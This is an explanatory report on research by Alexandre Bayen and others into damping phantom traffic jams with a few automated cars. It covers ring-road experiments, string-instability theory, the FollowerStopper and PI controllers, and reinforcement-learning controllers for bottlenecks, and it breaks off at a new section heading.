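# Alexandre Bayen's research on smoothing stop-and-go traffic with automated cars

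## Phantom traffic jams and the idea of controlling traffic from within

A stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam, is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road. Drivers who follow one another closely can cause one without an accident, a merge or any other obstacle. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, is one of a group of researchers, most of them in the United States, who try to damp these waves by putting a few automated vehicles among ordinary cars. In these vehicles, a controller sets the speed, but a person may still steer.

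The best-known demonstration comes from Japan. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round. The drivers set off at nearly even spacing and about 30 km/h. Their only instructions were to follow the car ahead safely and try to keep up their cruising speed. Traffic ran smoothly at first, but the gaps between cars grew increasingly uneven, and within about three minutes five cars had bunched into a jam. Cars in the jam stopped briefly, while the others drove at about 40 km/h.

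The jam moved against the traffic at roughly 20 km/h. As cars pull away from the front of a jam and others arrive at the back, the jam shifts upstream. Traces of real highway traffic from a 1967 aerial photograph show a jam moving at about the same speed, and a run with 23 cars on the track gave the same figure.

Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck is only a trigger. A tunnel or an on-ramp pushes the density of cars past a critical value, and the instability then causes the jam. The ring experiment proves that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but 22 cars on a test track can't show how often this happens on highways. The drivers also had an unusually hard task, with little more than ten metres of road per car (including the car itself) at 30 km/h.

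In December 2009 many of the same researchers tested a range of densities. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) describes how they ran between 10 and 40 cars of a single model on a 314-metre circle inside the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars. Jams appeared with 28 or more, although traffic could also flow freely with 28 to 30. That puts the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. Traffic on Japanese expressways breaks down at about 25 cars per kilometre, but cars there travel three times as fast and need about three times the spacing, so the two figures are roughly consistent.

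On the first day, however, the fluctuations in speed did not increase with density, even with as many as 40 cars on the circle. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extreme caution among the drivers and left that day's crowded sessions out of the main analysis. That choice is defensible for estimating a critical density, but the discarded sessions also suggest that crowding alone is not enough to make a wave, and that the way people drive matters too.

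### Why small disturbances grow

Both ingredients appear in the optimal velocity model, which Masako Bando and colleagues, Sugiyama among them, developed in the 1990s. Sugiyama's team relied on it to decide how many cars the ring needed. In this model each driver's acceleration is

a[V(s) − v].

Here v is the car's current speed and s is the gap to the car ahead. V(s) is the speed the driver wants at that gap, which is close to zero when the gap is tiny and levels off at some maximum when the road ahead is open. The sensitivity a, measured per second, is how quickly the driver corrects the difference between v and V(s), so a correction takes roughly 1/a seconds. The slope V'(s) is how much the desired speed rises for each extra metre of gap.

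If every car has the same gap and travels at V(s), nobody has any reason to speed up or slow down. To find out whether this uniform flow survives a nudge, Helbing and Johansson (2008), in *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection of Second-Order Traffic Flow Models*, add a small wave to the speeds and gaps and work out whether it grows or dies away. On a long road it grows when

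V'(s) > a/2.

The threshold is slightly higher on a small ring, because only waves that fit the circumference can exist. For 22 cars, the formula gives 0.51a.

A driver who reacts strongly but slowly to the gap is still going too fast as it closes, and then has to brake harder than the car in front did. The next driver faces a larger change in speed and brakes harder still. This growth of a small disturbance in speed as it passes from each car to the one behind is called string instability.

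If a = 1 per second and V' = 0.8 per second, a gap that shrinks by one metre lowers the desired speed by 0.8 metres per second, and the driver needs about a second to adjust. Uniform flow is unstable because V' is larger than half of a, which is 0.5 per second.

*How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2024) gives a formula for the size of one car's oscillation relative to that of the car ahead. By this formula, with the numbers above, each car enlarges any oscillation that takes longer than about eight seconds per cycle. Oscillations with a cycle of about eleven and a half seconds grow fastest, by 8 per cent per car. A driver would not notice an 8 per cent increase, but it compounds over twenty cars, so a fluctuation of 1 km/h at the front becomes one of about 4.5 km/h at the back.

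Brisker drivers would cure this. With a = 2 per second the threshold rises to 1 per second, and the same slope of 0.8 is harmless. Drivers whose desired speed depended less steeply on the gap would cure it as well. The slope is also small on a nearly empty road, where everyone drives at the maximum anyway, and again in very dense traffic, which is why Helbing and Johansson find that traffic tends to be unstable at medium densities. (The calculation covers only the onset. Once cars are stopping, the disturbance is no longer small and the approximation fails.)

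The same arithmetic suggests that a few cars that damp oscillations could steady many others. Mixed autonomy is traffic in which some cars are automated and people drive the rest, and the penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are automated and under control. In Bahavarnia and Taha's analysis of a ring, the flow is string stable if the product of all the cars' growth factors is at most one at every oscillation frequency. Twenty of the human drivers in the example together multiply the worst oscillation by about 4.5. A single automated vehicle among them can cancel that growth if it passes on no more than about 22 per cent of the oscillation it meets, though the product must also stay at or below one at all the other frequencies.

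This reasoning implies that one automated vehicle can stabilise any number of human-driven ones if there is no noise and no limit on how strongly its controller can react. Bahavarnia and Taha show that when the controller's settings have realistic upper and lower bounds, each automated vehicle can stabilise only a limited number of human-driven ones, so a minimum share of the traffic must be automated. Even this limited result assumes a single lane, small disturbances and no ramps.

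### From sensing traffic to controlling it

Road authorities already try to influence traffic, mostly from fixed locations. Ramp signals hold cars back at motorway entrances, and variable speed limit signs on overhead gantries slow traffic on the main road. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) note in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* that this equipment is expensive to install, so operators can act in only a few places. A wave travelling at 20 km/h takes three minutes to cover a kilometre, and no sign or signal can act on it between two gantries.

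Lagrangian control influences traffic through vehicles that move with it. The term comes from fluid mechanics, where a Lagrangian description follows a parcel of fluid along its path and an Eulerian one describes the flow at a fixed point. Bayen and Daniel Work, who later worked with him on wave damping, had first used the distinction for measurement. In *Lagrangian Sensing*, by Work, Tossavainen and colleagues including Bayen, the moving sensors are mobile phones and the fixed ones are devices such as the wire loops under the road surface that detect cars.

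*Evaluation of traffic data obtained via GPS-enabled mobile phones* (Herrera, Work and colleagues, 2010) reports that some 30 per cent of California's 25,000 loop detectors were not working properly on a typical day. Researchers tested the alternative, GPS phones in cars, on 8 February 2008 in an experiment nicknamed Mobile Century. For eight hours, 165 Berkeley students took turns driving 100 cars in circuits on Interstate 880 near Union City, California, each car carrying a Nokia phone with GPS. The planners expected about 6,000 vehicles an hour and wanted each test car to come round every 20 minutes, which would make 300 passes an hour, or 5 per cent of the flow. *Mobile Century Final Report for TO 1021 and TO 1029* (Bayen, 2010) gives the average penetration rate they sustained as about 3 per cent.

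To check the phone data, the team filmed number plates from bridges and recovered the true travel times of 4,268 vehicles. Estimates from the phones nearly always fell within one standard deviation of the average travel time, whereas the loops, on average 0.35 miles apart, tended to underestimate travel times. The phone data also showed the wave of slow traffic behind a five-car accident that morning. Herrera and colleagues conclude that phones in 2 to 3 per cent of cars give accurate speeds. Work and colleagues put the figure at 2 to 5 per cent, and Stern and colleagues, looking back on this line of work, at 3 to 5 per cent. The experiment covered a single day on one road, and its student drivers may not have driven like everyone else.

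Bayen was the principal investigator of Mobile Century. Work, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was first author of the paper on Lagrangian sensing and second author of the main account of the experiment. He was also a visiting researcher at Nokia from 2008 to 2010, according to a biography for the University of Illinois' *frontiers big data symposium*. Nokia developed the project's scheme for collecting phone data without tracking individuals, and California's transport department paid for much of the project.

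Stern and colleagues, including Work, present control as the next step after sensing. They suggest that if a few per cent of vehicles can measure traffic, perhaps a few per cent can smooth it. This argument is weaker than it looks. A few phones are enough to measure traffic because neighbouring cars travel at similar speeds, so one reading represents many cars, but an automated vehicle has to change how the drivers behind it drive. In a single lane those drivers have to follow, and the reasoning about growth factors applies. On a motorway they can overtake, or another driver can cut into the gap the automated vehicle has left. The result then depends heavily on the size of that gap.

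The idea of absorbing a jam with one car was not entirely new either. Stern and colleagues describe an earlier test of "slow-in, fast-out" driving, with five cars on a closed course. The lead driver slowed down and sped up again as if passing through a wave, and the third car, which had left a large gap beforehand, kept its speed and absorbed the disturbance. The slowdown in that test was staged, whereas drivers on a ring like Sugiyama's create the wave unintentionally.

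### Who did what

In a ring-road experiment in Tucson, Arizona, one controlled car damped the waves. Besides fuel use and braking, the team measured throughput, the number of vehicles passing a point per hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dates the experiment to 2016 and names Maria Laura Delle Monache, Benedetto Piccoli, Benjamin Seibold, Jonathan Sprinkle and Work as its leaders. When the results were published, the five worked at different institutions, and Work had moved from Berkeley to the University of Illinois. Delle Monache, Raphael Stern and Shumo Cui share first authorship of the paper on the experiment. The experiment was not Bayen's, and he is not among the paper's fourteen authors, but the groups involved later joined forces.

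Bayen's laboratory soon followed with Flow, a software package that connects traffic simulators to deep reinforcement learning tools. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward such as the average speed of all the cars. In deep RL, the controller is a neural network with several layers. The Berkeley group used Flow to train its own controller, which reproduced the Tucson finding, and then moved on to other kinds of road.

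In 2019 Bayen, Piccoli, Seibold, Sprinkle and Work founded the CIRCLES consortium (Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing, where CAV means connected and automated vehicle). Delle Monache and Jonathan Lee joined shortly after. The consortium aimed to take wave damping from rings and simulations to real traffic, starting with the factory-installed adaptive cruise control (ACC) that many new cars already had. ACC holds a set speed, or a set gap when there is a car ahead. Manufacturers had designed it mainly for safety and comfort, as Lee and colleagues observe, and the consortium wanted to use the same hardware to smooth traffic.

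Bayen, Pappas and colleagues (2021) projected in *STEAD*, a poster for a project within CIRCLES, that eliminating stop-and-go waves could cut the energy inefficiency of freeways by more than 10 per cent, with automated cars making up less than 5 per cent of traffic. The consortium later ran its test with 100 cars on a Tennessee highway in November 2022.

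## The Tucson experiment with one controlled car on a ring road

The Tucson team repeated Sugiyama's ring-road experiment with one car that could resist the wave. Stern and colleagues used small cones to mark out a flat, single-lane circle 260 metres in circumference, 30 metres longer than the Japanese ring because American cars are bigger (the fleet included pick-ups, minivans and two Chevrolet Suburbans). Experiments A and B had 21 cars and experiment C had 22. One car, the University of Arizona's Cognitive and Autonomous Test Vehicle, could set its own speed while a trained driver steered.

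University employees drove the other cars. The team asked them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic, without tailgating, but to make a point of catching up whenever a gap opened. The instruction to catch up kept them from smoothing the wave themselves, so any smoothing had to come from the controlled car. It probably also made waves more likely than they would have been without the instruction. The drivers knew that the controlled car would switch between manual and automatic driving, and the team told them not to try to guess which mode was on.

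Each run lasted about seven to ten minutes, to limit fatigue, and began with the cars evenly spaced. A 360-degree camera at the centre of the ring tracked their positions, and a logger in each car recorded its fuel use. A person drove the controlled car at first. The team counted a wave as present once the standard deviation of the cars' speeds passed 2.5 metres per second, and let it run for at least 45 seconds before trying to damp it.

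### Two ways of choosing a speed

A car in a stop-and-go wave sometimes drives faster than the average speed of traffic and sometimes slower. If it drove at the average speed throughout, it would cover the same distance in the same time with less braking. The gap in front of it would open when the car ahead sped up and close when that car slowed, and the drivers behind would have a steady car to follow. The controller therefore needs a value for the average speed and must avoid hitting the car ahead.

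FollowerStopper, the controller in experiment A, gets the speed from outside. People give it a desired speed U, and it drives at U unless the gap is too short. How short is too short depends on how fast the gap is closing. If w is the closing speed (zero when the gap is steady or growing), three boundaries lie at the distances

s₁ = 4.5 + w²/(2 × 1.5)

s₂ = 5.25 + w²/(2 × 1.0)

s₃ = 6.0 + w²/(2 × 0.5)

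in metres. The second term in each is the distance needed to lose the closing speed at a constant deceleration, which is gentle for the outer boundary (0.5 m/s²) and firmer for the inner one (1.5 m/s²). The speed rule is then:

- Beyond s₃, drive at U.
- Between s₃ and s₂, slide from U down to the leader's speed as the gap shrinks.
- Between s₂ and s₁, slide from the leader's speed down to zero.
- Inside s₁, stop.

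(If the leader is faster than U, the rule uses U in place of the leader's speed.)

Suppose the car is travelling at 7 m/s, 12 metres behind a leader at 4 m/s, and the desired speed is 7.5 m/s. The gap is closing at 3 m/s, so the boundaries lie at 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. A gap of 12 metres is 2.25 metres into the outer band, which is 5.25 metres wide, and the commanded speed is

4 + (7.5 − 4) × 2.25/5.25 = 5.5 m/s.

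The car brakes to 1.5 m/s above its leader's speed, using up some of its gap so that the driver behind has a milder slowdown. When the leader pulls away again, the boundaries shrink to 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, and the car returns to 7.5 m/s as soon as its gap exceeds 6 metres.

The controller in experiment C needs no outside help. It is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard industrial type that responds to both current and accumulated error. It estimates the traffic's average speed by averaging the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, roughly one lap. When the gap to the car ahead exceeds 7 metres, the controller raises its target speed above this average, by up to 1 m/s at 30 metres, so that the car doesn't keep falling further behind. At short gaps it matches the speed of the car ahead. At longer gaps it sets each new speed command halfway between the previous command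 and the target, which smooths sudden changes. The drawback is that a slow lap lowers the target for the next one.

In Experiment B, Matt Bunting, one of the paper's authors, drove the car without automation. He tried to hold a target speed of 14 and later 16 miles per hour, slowing down only for safety. An observer worked out the target from the average speed of the previous lap.

### Results

In experiment A, the wave appeared after 79 seconds, and the team switched FollowerStopper on at 126 seconds with a desired speed of 6.5 m/s. This weakened the wave but did not remove it. A setting of 7 m/s worked better, and at 7.5 m/s traffic was almost smooth. At 8 m/s the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it repeatedly caught up with the car ahead and had to slow down, and the wave returned. Going back to 7.5 m/s damped it again. The wave reappeared after the team switched control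 off.

The table gives averages over all cars for three periods of each run: before the wave, during it, and in the best interval under control. Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed, and braking is the number of excessive braking events per vehicle per kilometre.

| Experiment and period | Speed variation (m/s) | Fuel (litres/100 km) | Braking | Throughput (vehicles/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
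| A, before the wave | 1.87 | 18.8 | 1.66 | 1,809 |
| A, wave | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| A, FollowerStopper at 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| B, before the wave | 2.11 | 20.6 | 3.88 | 1,665 |
| B, wave | 2.36 | 21.8 | 9.50 | 1,828 |
| B, trained driver at 16 mph | 1.19 | 17.0 | 2.27 | 2,008 |
| C, before the wave | 1.62 | 17.7 | 1.11 | 2,160 |
| C, wave | 3.85 | 29.0 | 9.66 | 1,755 |
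| C, PI controller | 1.74 | 20.9 | 2.47 | 1,711 |

The paper's introduction reports up to 40 per cent less fuel use and up to 15 per cent more throughput. Both figures come from experiment A, where fuel use fell by 42.5 per cent and throughput rose by 14.1 per cent. Fuel use fell by 22.1 per cent in B and 28.1 per cent in C. Throughput rose by 9.8 per cent in B but fell by 2.5 per cent in C.

These percentages compare the wave with the best controlled interval, which in A lasted 55 seconds, about a lap and a half. Later in the run, the team returned to the same 7.5 m/s setting to damp a new wave. Fuel use then averaged 16.7 litres, 32 per cent less than during the original wave, and throughput averaged 1,938 vehicles an hour, 6 per cent more.

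The savings are smaller when measured against traffic before the wave formed. In experiment A, that traffic used 18.8 litres per 100 kilometres, which makes the best saving 25 per cent. Even this may be generous, because the baseline includes the fuel 21 cars used to pull away from a standstill. In experiment C, the PI controller removed most of the wave and damped a second one that formed while it was running. Over the whole controlled interval, however, traffic used more fuel than in the first two and a half minutes, before the wave, braked more often and had about 21 per cent lower throughput.

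Each controller has only one reported run, which isn't enough to tell whether FollowerStopper's better numbers reflect its design, the smaller number of cars or luck. FollowerStopper also had the advantage that people outside the car chose its speed, as they did for Bunting. That help mattered, because in Experiment A a setting half a metre per second too high was enough to bring the wave back.

The evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement is much stronger. When Bunting went back to ordinary driving in experiment B, fuel use rose from 17.0 to 21.6 litres, almost exactly its level in the original wave, and braking events rose from 2.27 to 9.43. In experiment A, traffic responded to the setting in both directions within a few minutes. Fuel use there averaged only 17.4 litres after the switch-off, presumably because the new wave needed time to grow. Experiment B also suggests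 that a person with good advice about speed can provide a fair part of the benefit.

### Why a ring favours one car

One car in 21 is just under 5 per cent of the traffic, and Stern and colleagues treat the ring as a model of a long highway with the same share of controlled cars. The two are mathematically equivalent only if every group of 21 cars on the highway does the same thing at the same moment. Real traffic doesn't do this, and a ring also makes it easier in several ways for the controlled car to smooth traffic.

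The most important feature of the ring road is that every disturbance comes back to the same car. The numbers in the following example are this report's own illustration, not measurements. Suppose each driver amplifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, a little more than in the earlier worked example of string instability. Twenty drivers multiply it by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7. If the controlled car passes on a tenth of what reaches it, the disturbance shrinks to 0.67 of its previous size on every lap. With fifty drivers the factor is 1.1⁵⁰, or 117, and the disturbance grows to nearly twelve times its previous size on every lap. To prevent that growth, the controlled car would have to pass on less than 0.9 per cent of what reaches it.

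On a small ring road, the cars ahead of the controlled car are also the cars behind it, so it can calm the traffic it follows. On an open road, it influences only the traffic behind it, where other drivers amplify any disturbance it passes on until the disturbance reaches another automated vehicle, if there is one. New disturbances also keep arriving from the traffic ahead, which it cannot calm. *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) identifies this difference as a reason why controllers trained on small rings may not carry over to highways. Another is that the ring has no lane changes.

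A ring also has a fixed amount of space. If the controlled car keeps a shorter gap, the other cars have more room and their drivers go faster. Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, found in simulation that this kind of control could raise the speed of the whole ring by over 6 per cent with 5 per cent of the cars automated. On a straight road, a car that drives more slowly than the one ahead falls behind without affecting it.

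The controller's constants also suited the ring. The average gap in experiments A and B, calculated from the lengths of the cars, was 7.3 metres. FollowerStopper's outer boundary was 6 metres, so it had just enough room to hold its desired speed once traffic was even. A later driving-simulator experiment, *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022), used the same circumference and number of cars as the Tucson experiment because FollowerStopper's parameters had been tuned for them.

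### How many drivers one car can steady

The noise-free result that one automated car can stabilise any number of human drivers, which seems to contradict the fifty-driver example, dates from 2017. Cui, Seibold and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, gave the car an ordinary driver's behaviour plus one extra term,

c(v* − v),

which pulls its speed v towards v*, the speed of uniform flow. A large enough c makes the ring stable. The reason is easiest to see in the limit. A car that held v* and ignored its leader completely would pass on nothing, and 117 times nothing is still nothing.

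Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this result contradicts common sense, and they explain the problem with it. Stability here means that a disturbance eventually dies away. It first travels through all the human drivers, each of whom amplifies it, and the controlled car cannot act on it until it arrives. In their simulations of 44 cars, raising c changed what happened after the disturbance reached the controlled car but did not affect the peak before then. Real drivers also produce small disturbances all the time. When the model includes this noise, the typical deviation from uniform flow grows exponentially with a car's distance behind the automated one. They put the practical limit for one automated car at probably between 20 and 40 vehicles, and the Tucson ring was near the bottom of that range.

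Later proofs have refined the theory without removing this limit. Zheng and colleagues showed that a ring with one automated car is stabilisable but not completely controllable. The car can calm the traffic but can't bring it to every state, for instance because the gaps must always add up to the same total. Their result corrects Cui and colleagues on a small technical point, since the earlier analysis had already set aside the one harmless exception. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the automated car can observe the whole ring, whereas the Tucson car measured only its own speed and the gap ahead.

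Hayat, Piccoli and Truong (2023) proved in *Dissipation of Traffic Jams Using a Single Autonomous Vehicle* that neither the strength of the control nor the rate at which disturbances decay has to depend on the number of cars. However, the time needed to stabilise the ring does depend on it, as does how far from uniform flow the traffic can be at the start. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that one car can clear a full jam on a long ring, and the controlled car can ignore the car ahead only while the gap between them is large enough.

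With limits on the controller's settings, the share of automated cars needed can be much higher. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2026) gives an example in which 24 identical human drivers need four automated cars, or one for every six drivers, whereas in Tucson one was enough for twenty. This may be partly because the example requires the automated car to respond to its gap and its leader's speed with at least a certain strength, and the best settings found are almost exactly at those minimums. FollowerStopper doesn't respond to either beyond its outer boundary. In another example, with twelve slightly different drivers, one automated car is enough, but it allows 28 per cent larger deviations than three cars do and leaves a 92 per cent smaller margin before the traffic becomes unstable again.

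Simulation can supply the repetition that the Tucson runs lack. For *The Lord of the Ring Road* (2022), Fang-Chieh Chou, Alben Bagabaldo and Bayen compared ten controllers in more than 3,000 simulated ring runs. Traffic generally improved as the share of automated cars rose, though one controller showed the opposite trend. For most controllers, spacing the automated cars out or grouping them together made little difference. In *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, McClain and Bhadani (2025) tested FollowerStopper on a simulated 100-metre ring with nine human drivers. Waves appeared sooner when those drivers had a reaction delay of half a second, but one FollowerStopper car still prevented them. This test was easier than Tucson's because it had fewer drivers and the controller ran from the start, whereas in Tucson a wave had already formed.

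### Is FollowerStopper safe at higher speeds?

FollowerStopper's boundaries depend on how fast the gap is closing, not on the car's own speed. When two cars travel at the same speed, the outer boundary is 6 metres, whether that speed is 7 m/s or 30 m/s. The car covers 6 metres in almost 0.9 seconds at 7 m/s, which is close but tolerable on a test track, and in 0.2 seconds at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

Bayen worked on this problem with Chou and Marsalis Gibson at Berkeley and with Rahul Bhadani and Sprinkle at Arizona, both members of the Tucson team. At the time, nobody had physically tested the controller above 8 m/s. In *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021) treat safety as a game between two cars. The leader chooses its acceleration, within realistic bounds, to cause a collision, while FollowerStopper follows its rule. For every combination of gap, speed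 difference and speed, they compute the smallest gap the leader could ever force. The safe set consists of the combinations for which that gap stays above zero.

FollowerStopper met this standard. The safe set contained every situation in more than 1,100 miles of data from a single human driver, at speeds of up to 30 m/s. But when the team simulated the controller following real cars from recorded data, it stayed around 5 metres behind them at low speed and left only a short gap even at high speed, where the human driver had kept much further back. The safety guarantee covers collisions only within the model, and such short gaps leave little time to respond to anything the model omits.

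Chou and colleagues then required a gap of at least 0.4 seconds, the shortest in the driver's data, and FollowerStopper failed this test. They fixed this by extending the three boundaries by the distance the car travels at its current speed in 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 seconds, respectively. With the Tucson constants, this moves the outer boundary from 6 metres to 60 at 30 m/s. The modified controller passed the stricter test and, in simulation, followed other cars much more like a human driver.

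With the extra distance, however, even the innermost boundary, inside which the car has to stop, would be at 7.5 metres when the car is travelling at 7.5 m/s. That is slightly more than the average gap on the Tucson ring, so the safer version could not have held the speed that worked best in experiment A without taking room from the other cars. Chou and colleagues checked its safety and following distance but did not test whether it still damps waves.

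## Deep reinforcement learning, from the ring road to a bottleneck

People must choose FollowerStopper's boundaries and desired speed. Bayen's group at Berkeley wanted a method that could determine how an automated car should drive without such tuning, including on roads for which nobody had designed a controller.

### How Flow trains a controller

Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) built a tool for this called Flow, which joins two existing programs. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is a traffic simulator that moves every car on a road network forward in small time steps, and rllab is a library of reinforcement learning methods. A researcher using Flow chooses the road, the mix of cars, what the automated cars can observe and what reward to give.

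*Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) describes the training loop. The controller receives the current state of the traffic and returns an action, such as an acceleration. SUMO applies the action, moves the cars and returns the next state and a reward. Flow stores the results, and when it has enough, an optimiser updates the controller.

The optimiser tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

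where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. In the ring experiments γ was 0.999, so a reward about 700 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one. During training the controller's accelerations are partly random. If an unusual acceleration leads to more reward than expected, the optimiser makes it more likely next time.

Deep reinforcement learning can train a controller without anyone solving the equations of traffic flow or even describing what good driving looks like. But training fits the controller to the simulated drivers, so it may do badly among people who drive differently.

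### The ring road again

Wu and colleagues simulated 22 cars on the ring, one of them automated. The others followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with some random noise added. This standard formula calculates a driver's acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. The ring's length ranged from 180 to 380 metres, so the controller drove in both dense and light traffic.

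The automated car observed only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, sometimes with a penalty for accelerating too much. The controller needs that average only during training. Afterwards it runs on the three measurements, which a car's own sensors can supply. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, a set of slides by Wu, Vinitsky and colleagues (2017), gives an earlier version of the reward, based on the deviation from a target speed that somebody would have had to work out first.

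In this simulation, uniform flow on a 260-metre ring is 4.82 m/s. The learned controllers damped the waves and came close to that speed, while FollowerStopper reached 4.15 m/s, about 14 per cent below it. The Tucson team's PI controller did well at the density it was tuned for and in lighter traffic, but in denser traffic speeds fell almost to those of uncontrolled stop-and-go driving. The learned controllers also worked at densities outside their training range, and a version with no memory of past observations did nearly as well as one with memory.

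The comparison is a little unfair to FollowerStopper. Wu and colleagues gave it one fixed desired speed, the highest that worked, but they also found that it could reach higher speeds if the setting was raised in steps, as the Tucson team had done. The simulated drivers were also much slower than the real ones, who at best averaged about 7 m/s on a ring of the same length with one car fewer. So although the simulation reproduces the finding that one car can calm the ring, its ranking of the controllers may not hold for real drivers.

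Training also produced behaviour that engineers already knew. In *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) report that learned controllers stabilised traffic and formed platoons, rows of cars driving close together. The Flow paper reports that, on a 230-metre ring with 22 cars, the average speed was 3.70 m/s with three automated cars in a row and 4.44 m/s with eleven. Both speeds are higher than the 3.45 m/s of uniform flow among human drivers at that density, because the short gaps in the platoon left more road for the other cars.

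On a two-lane ring with 44 cars, six automated cars that all started in one lane spread out three to a lane, and neither lane developed waves. On a figure-of-eight with 14 cars and a crossing without signals, a single automated car raised the average speed by 57 per cent, because the cars no longer had to queue at the crossing. In these experiments, however, the controller observed the position and speed of every car on the road, far more than a car's sensors could detect.

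The group also tried the problem without any learning. Wu, Bayen and Mehta (2018), in *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles*, start from the condition that the product of the cars' growth factors must not exceed one. If H is each human driver's factor and R the automated car's, the car can steady n drivers as long as

n ≤ −log R / log H

at every frequency that human drivers amplify. They add a second condition, that the automated car's gap must stay within fixed bounds, which rules out a car that simply ignores its leader.

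The best controller that met both conditions could steady up to 16 identical drivers, a penetration rate of 6 per cent. It ignores the gap and responds only to the difference in speed from the car ahead and to its own deviation from the speed of uniform flow. It therefore needs to be given the uniform-flow speed, which the learned controller does not. But unlike a neural network, it comes with an analysis that explains why it works, at least for small disturbances in a single lane with drivers who react without delay.

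### Why a bottleneck needs a different remedy

A capacity drop, unlike a stop-and-go wave, happens at a fixed place, such as a lane merge. As more cars arrive, more get through, until the inflow passes a critical level and the outflow suddenly falls. Cars then arrive faster than they leave, so a queue grows. Lowering the inflow slightly doesn't restore the old outflow, because the queue has to clear first.

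Too many cars are trying to enter at once, so driving smoothly doesn't solve this problem. Some have to wait before the merge, and if they wait long enough to keep the inflow below the critical level, more cars get through per hour. Ramp signals normally make cars wait, but an automated car can do it too by stopping before the merge, since the drivers behind it in its lane have to stop as well.

In *Lagrangian Control through Deep-RL*, Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a scaled-down model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, in which four lanes merge into two and then into one. Outflow fell when more than about 1,400 vehicles an hour arrived. Flow Project's *Bottleneck Control* (2018), a page on the software's website that describes this work, gives a figure closer to 1,600.

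With 10 per cent of the cars automated, outflow rose by 25 per cent at high inflows. The learned strategy resembled a traffic light, with some lanes going while others waited. It performed about as well as ramp signals at high inflows, but worse at low ones. Flow Project argues that this doesn't matter, because nobody would apply control before congestion sets in. That is reasonable, but something would then have to detect when to switch the control on.

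In the group's benchmarks from the same year, as Robohub describes them, a single computer controls all the automated cars and traffic lights. A real system of that kind would need a reliable link to every automated car. In the doctoral thesis *From sim-to-real*, Vinitsky (2022) recounts how the bottleneck began as one of these benchmarks and became a study of cars with no central controller.

### Cars that act alone

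That study, *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020), keeps the four-two-one layout, whereas the real bridge goes from 15 lanes to 8 to 5. In its model, traffic flows freely at inflows below 2,300 vehicles an hour and almost always jams above 2,500. When it jams, the outflow without control is about 1,550 vehicles an hour. The critical inflow is much higher than in the 2018 model, so the gains in the two studies are not directly comparable.

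Every automated car runs the same neural network on its own measurements. The network sets the car's acceleration only on the stretch just before the bottleneck, where it can hold the car back or let it go. Elsewhere, SUMO's standard driver model controls the car. The reward at each step is the number of vehicles that have just left the road, divided by 50, and all the automated cars receive the same reward.

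Learning is hard here because the reward for a car's decision to enter the bottleneck arrives more than 20 steps later, after many other cars have acted. Once the road has jammed, one car holding back makes almost no difference, so the algorithm may never learn that a jam can clear.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested three sets of observations. The smallest included the car's speed, how long it had been standing, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed, and the number of vehicles in the bottleneck. The largest covered the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in every lane, plus the vehicle count and average speeds on three stretches of road. The table shows the results with the largest set at an inflow of 3,500 vehicles an hour. The gains in the last column are relative to 1,550, the figure without control.

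| Penetration rate | Average number of human-driven cars behind each automated car | Outflow (vehicles/hour) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1,817 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 1,888 | 22% |
| 20% | 4 | 1,980 | 28% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2,034 | 31% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher gains, 20 per cent when 5 per cent of cars are automated and 33 per cent when 40 per cent are. By either count, the first 5 per cent of automated cars produce more than half the gain seen at 40 per cent. The choice of sensors hardly mattered at 5 per cent, where the smallest set gave an outflow of 1,803, but at 40 per cent the smallest set gave 1,878, well below the 2,034 in the table.

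All these controllers used a count of the vehicles in the bottleneck, which requires cameras or loop detectors at the roadside. Vinitsky and colleagues also trained controllers that used only the car's own position and radar-like measurements of nearby vehicles, with 10 per cent of vehicles automated. Outflow was about 100 vehicles an hour lower than with the roadside data but still well above the uncontrolled level. The researchers could not establish how these controllers estimated the state of the bottleneck.

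The result for each setting also comes from the best of 35 training runs, which began from random starting points. The team kept the network with the highest outflow. At 10 per cent most runs produced a good controller, but at 40 per cent training was so unstable that a better controller may exist.

### When waiting pays too well

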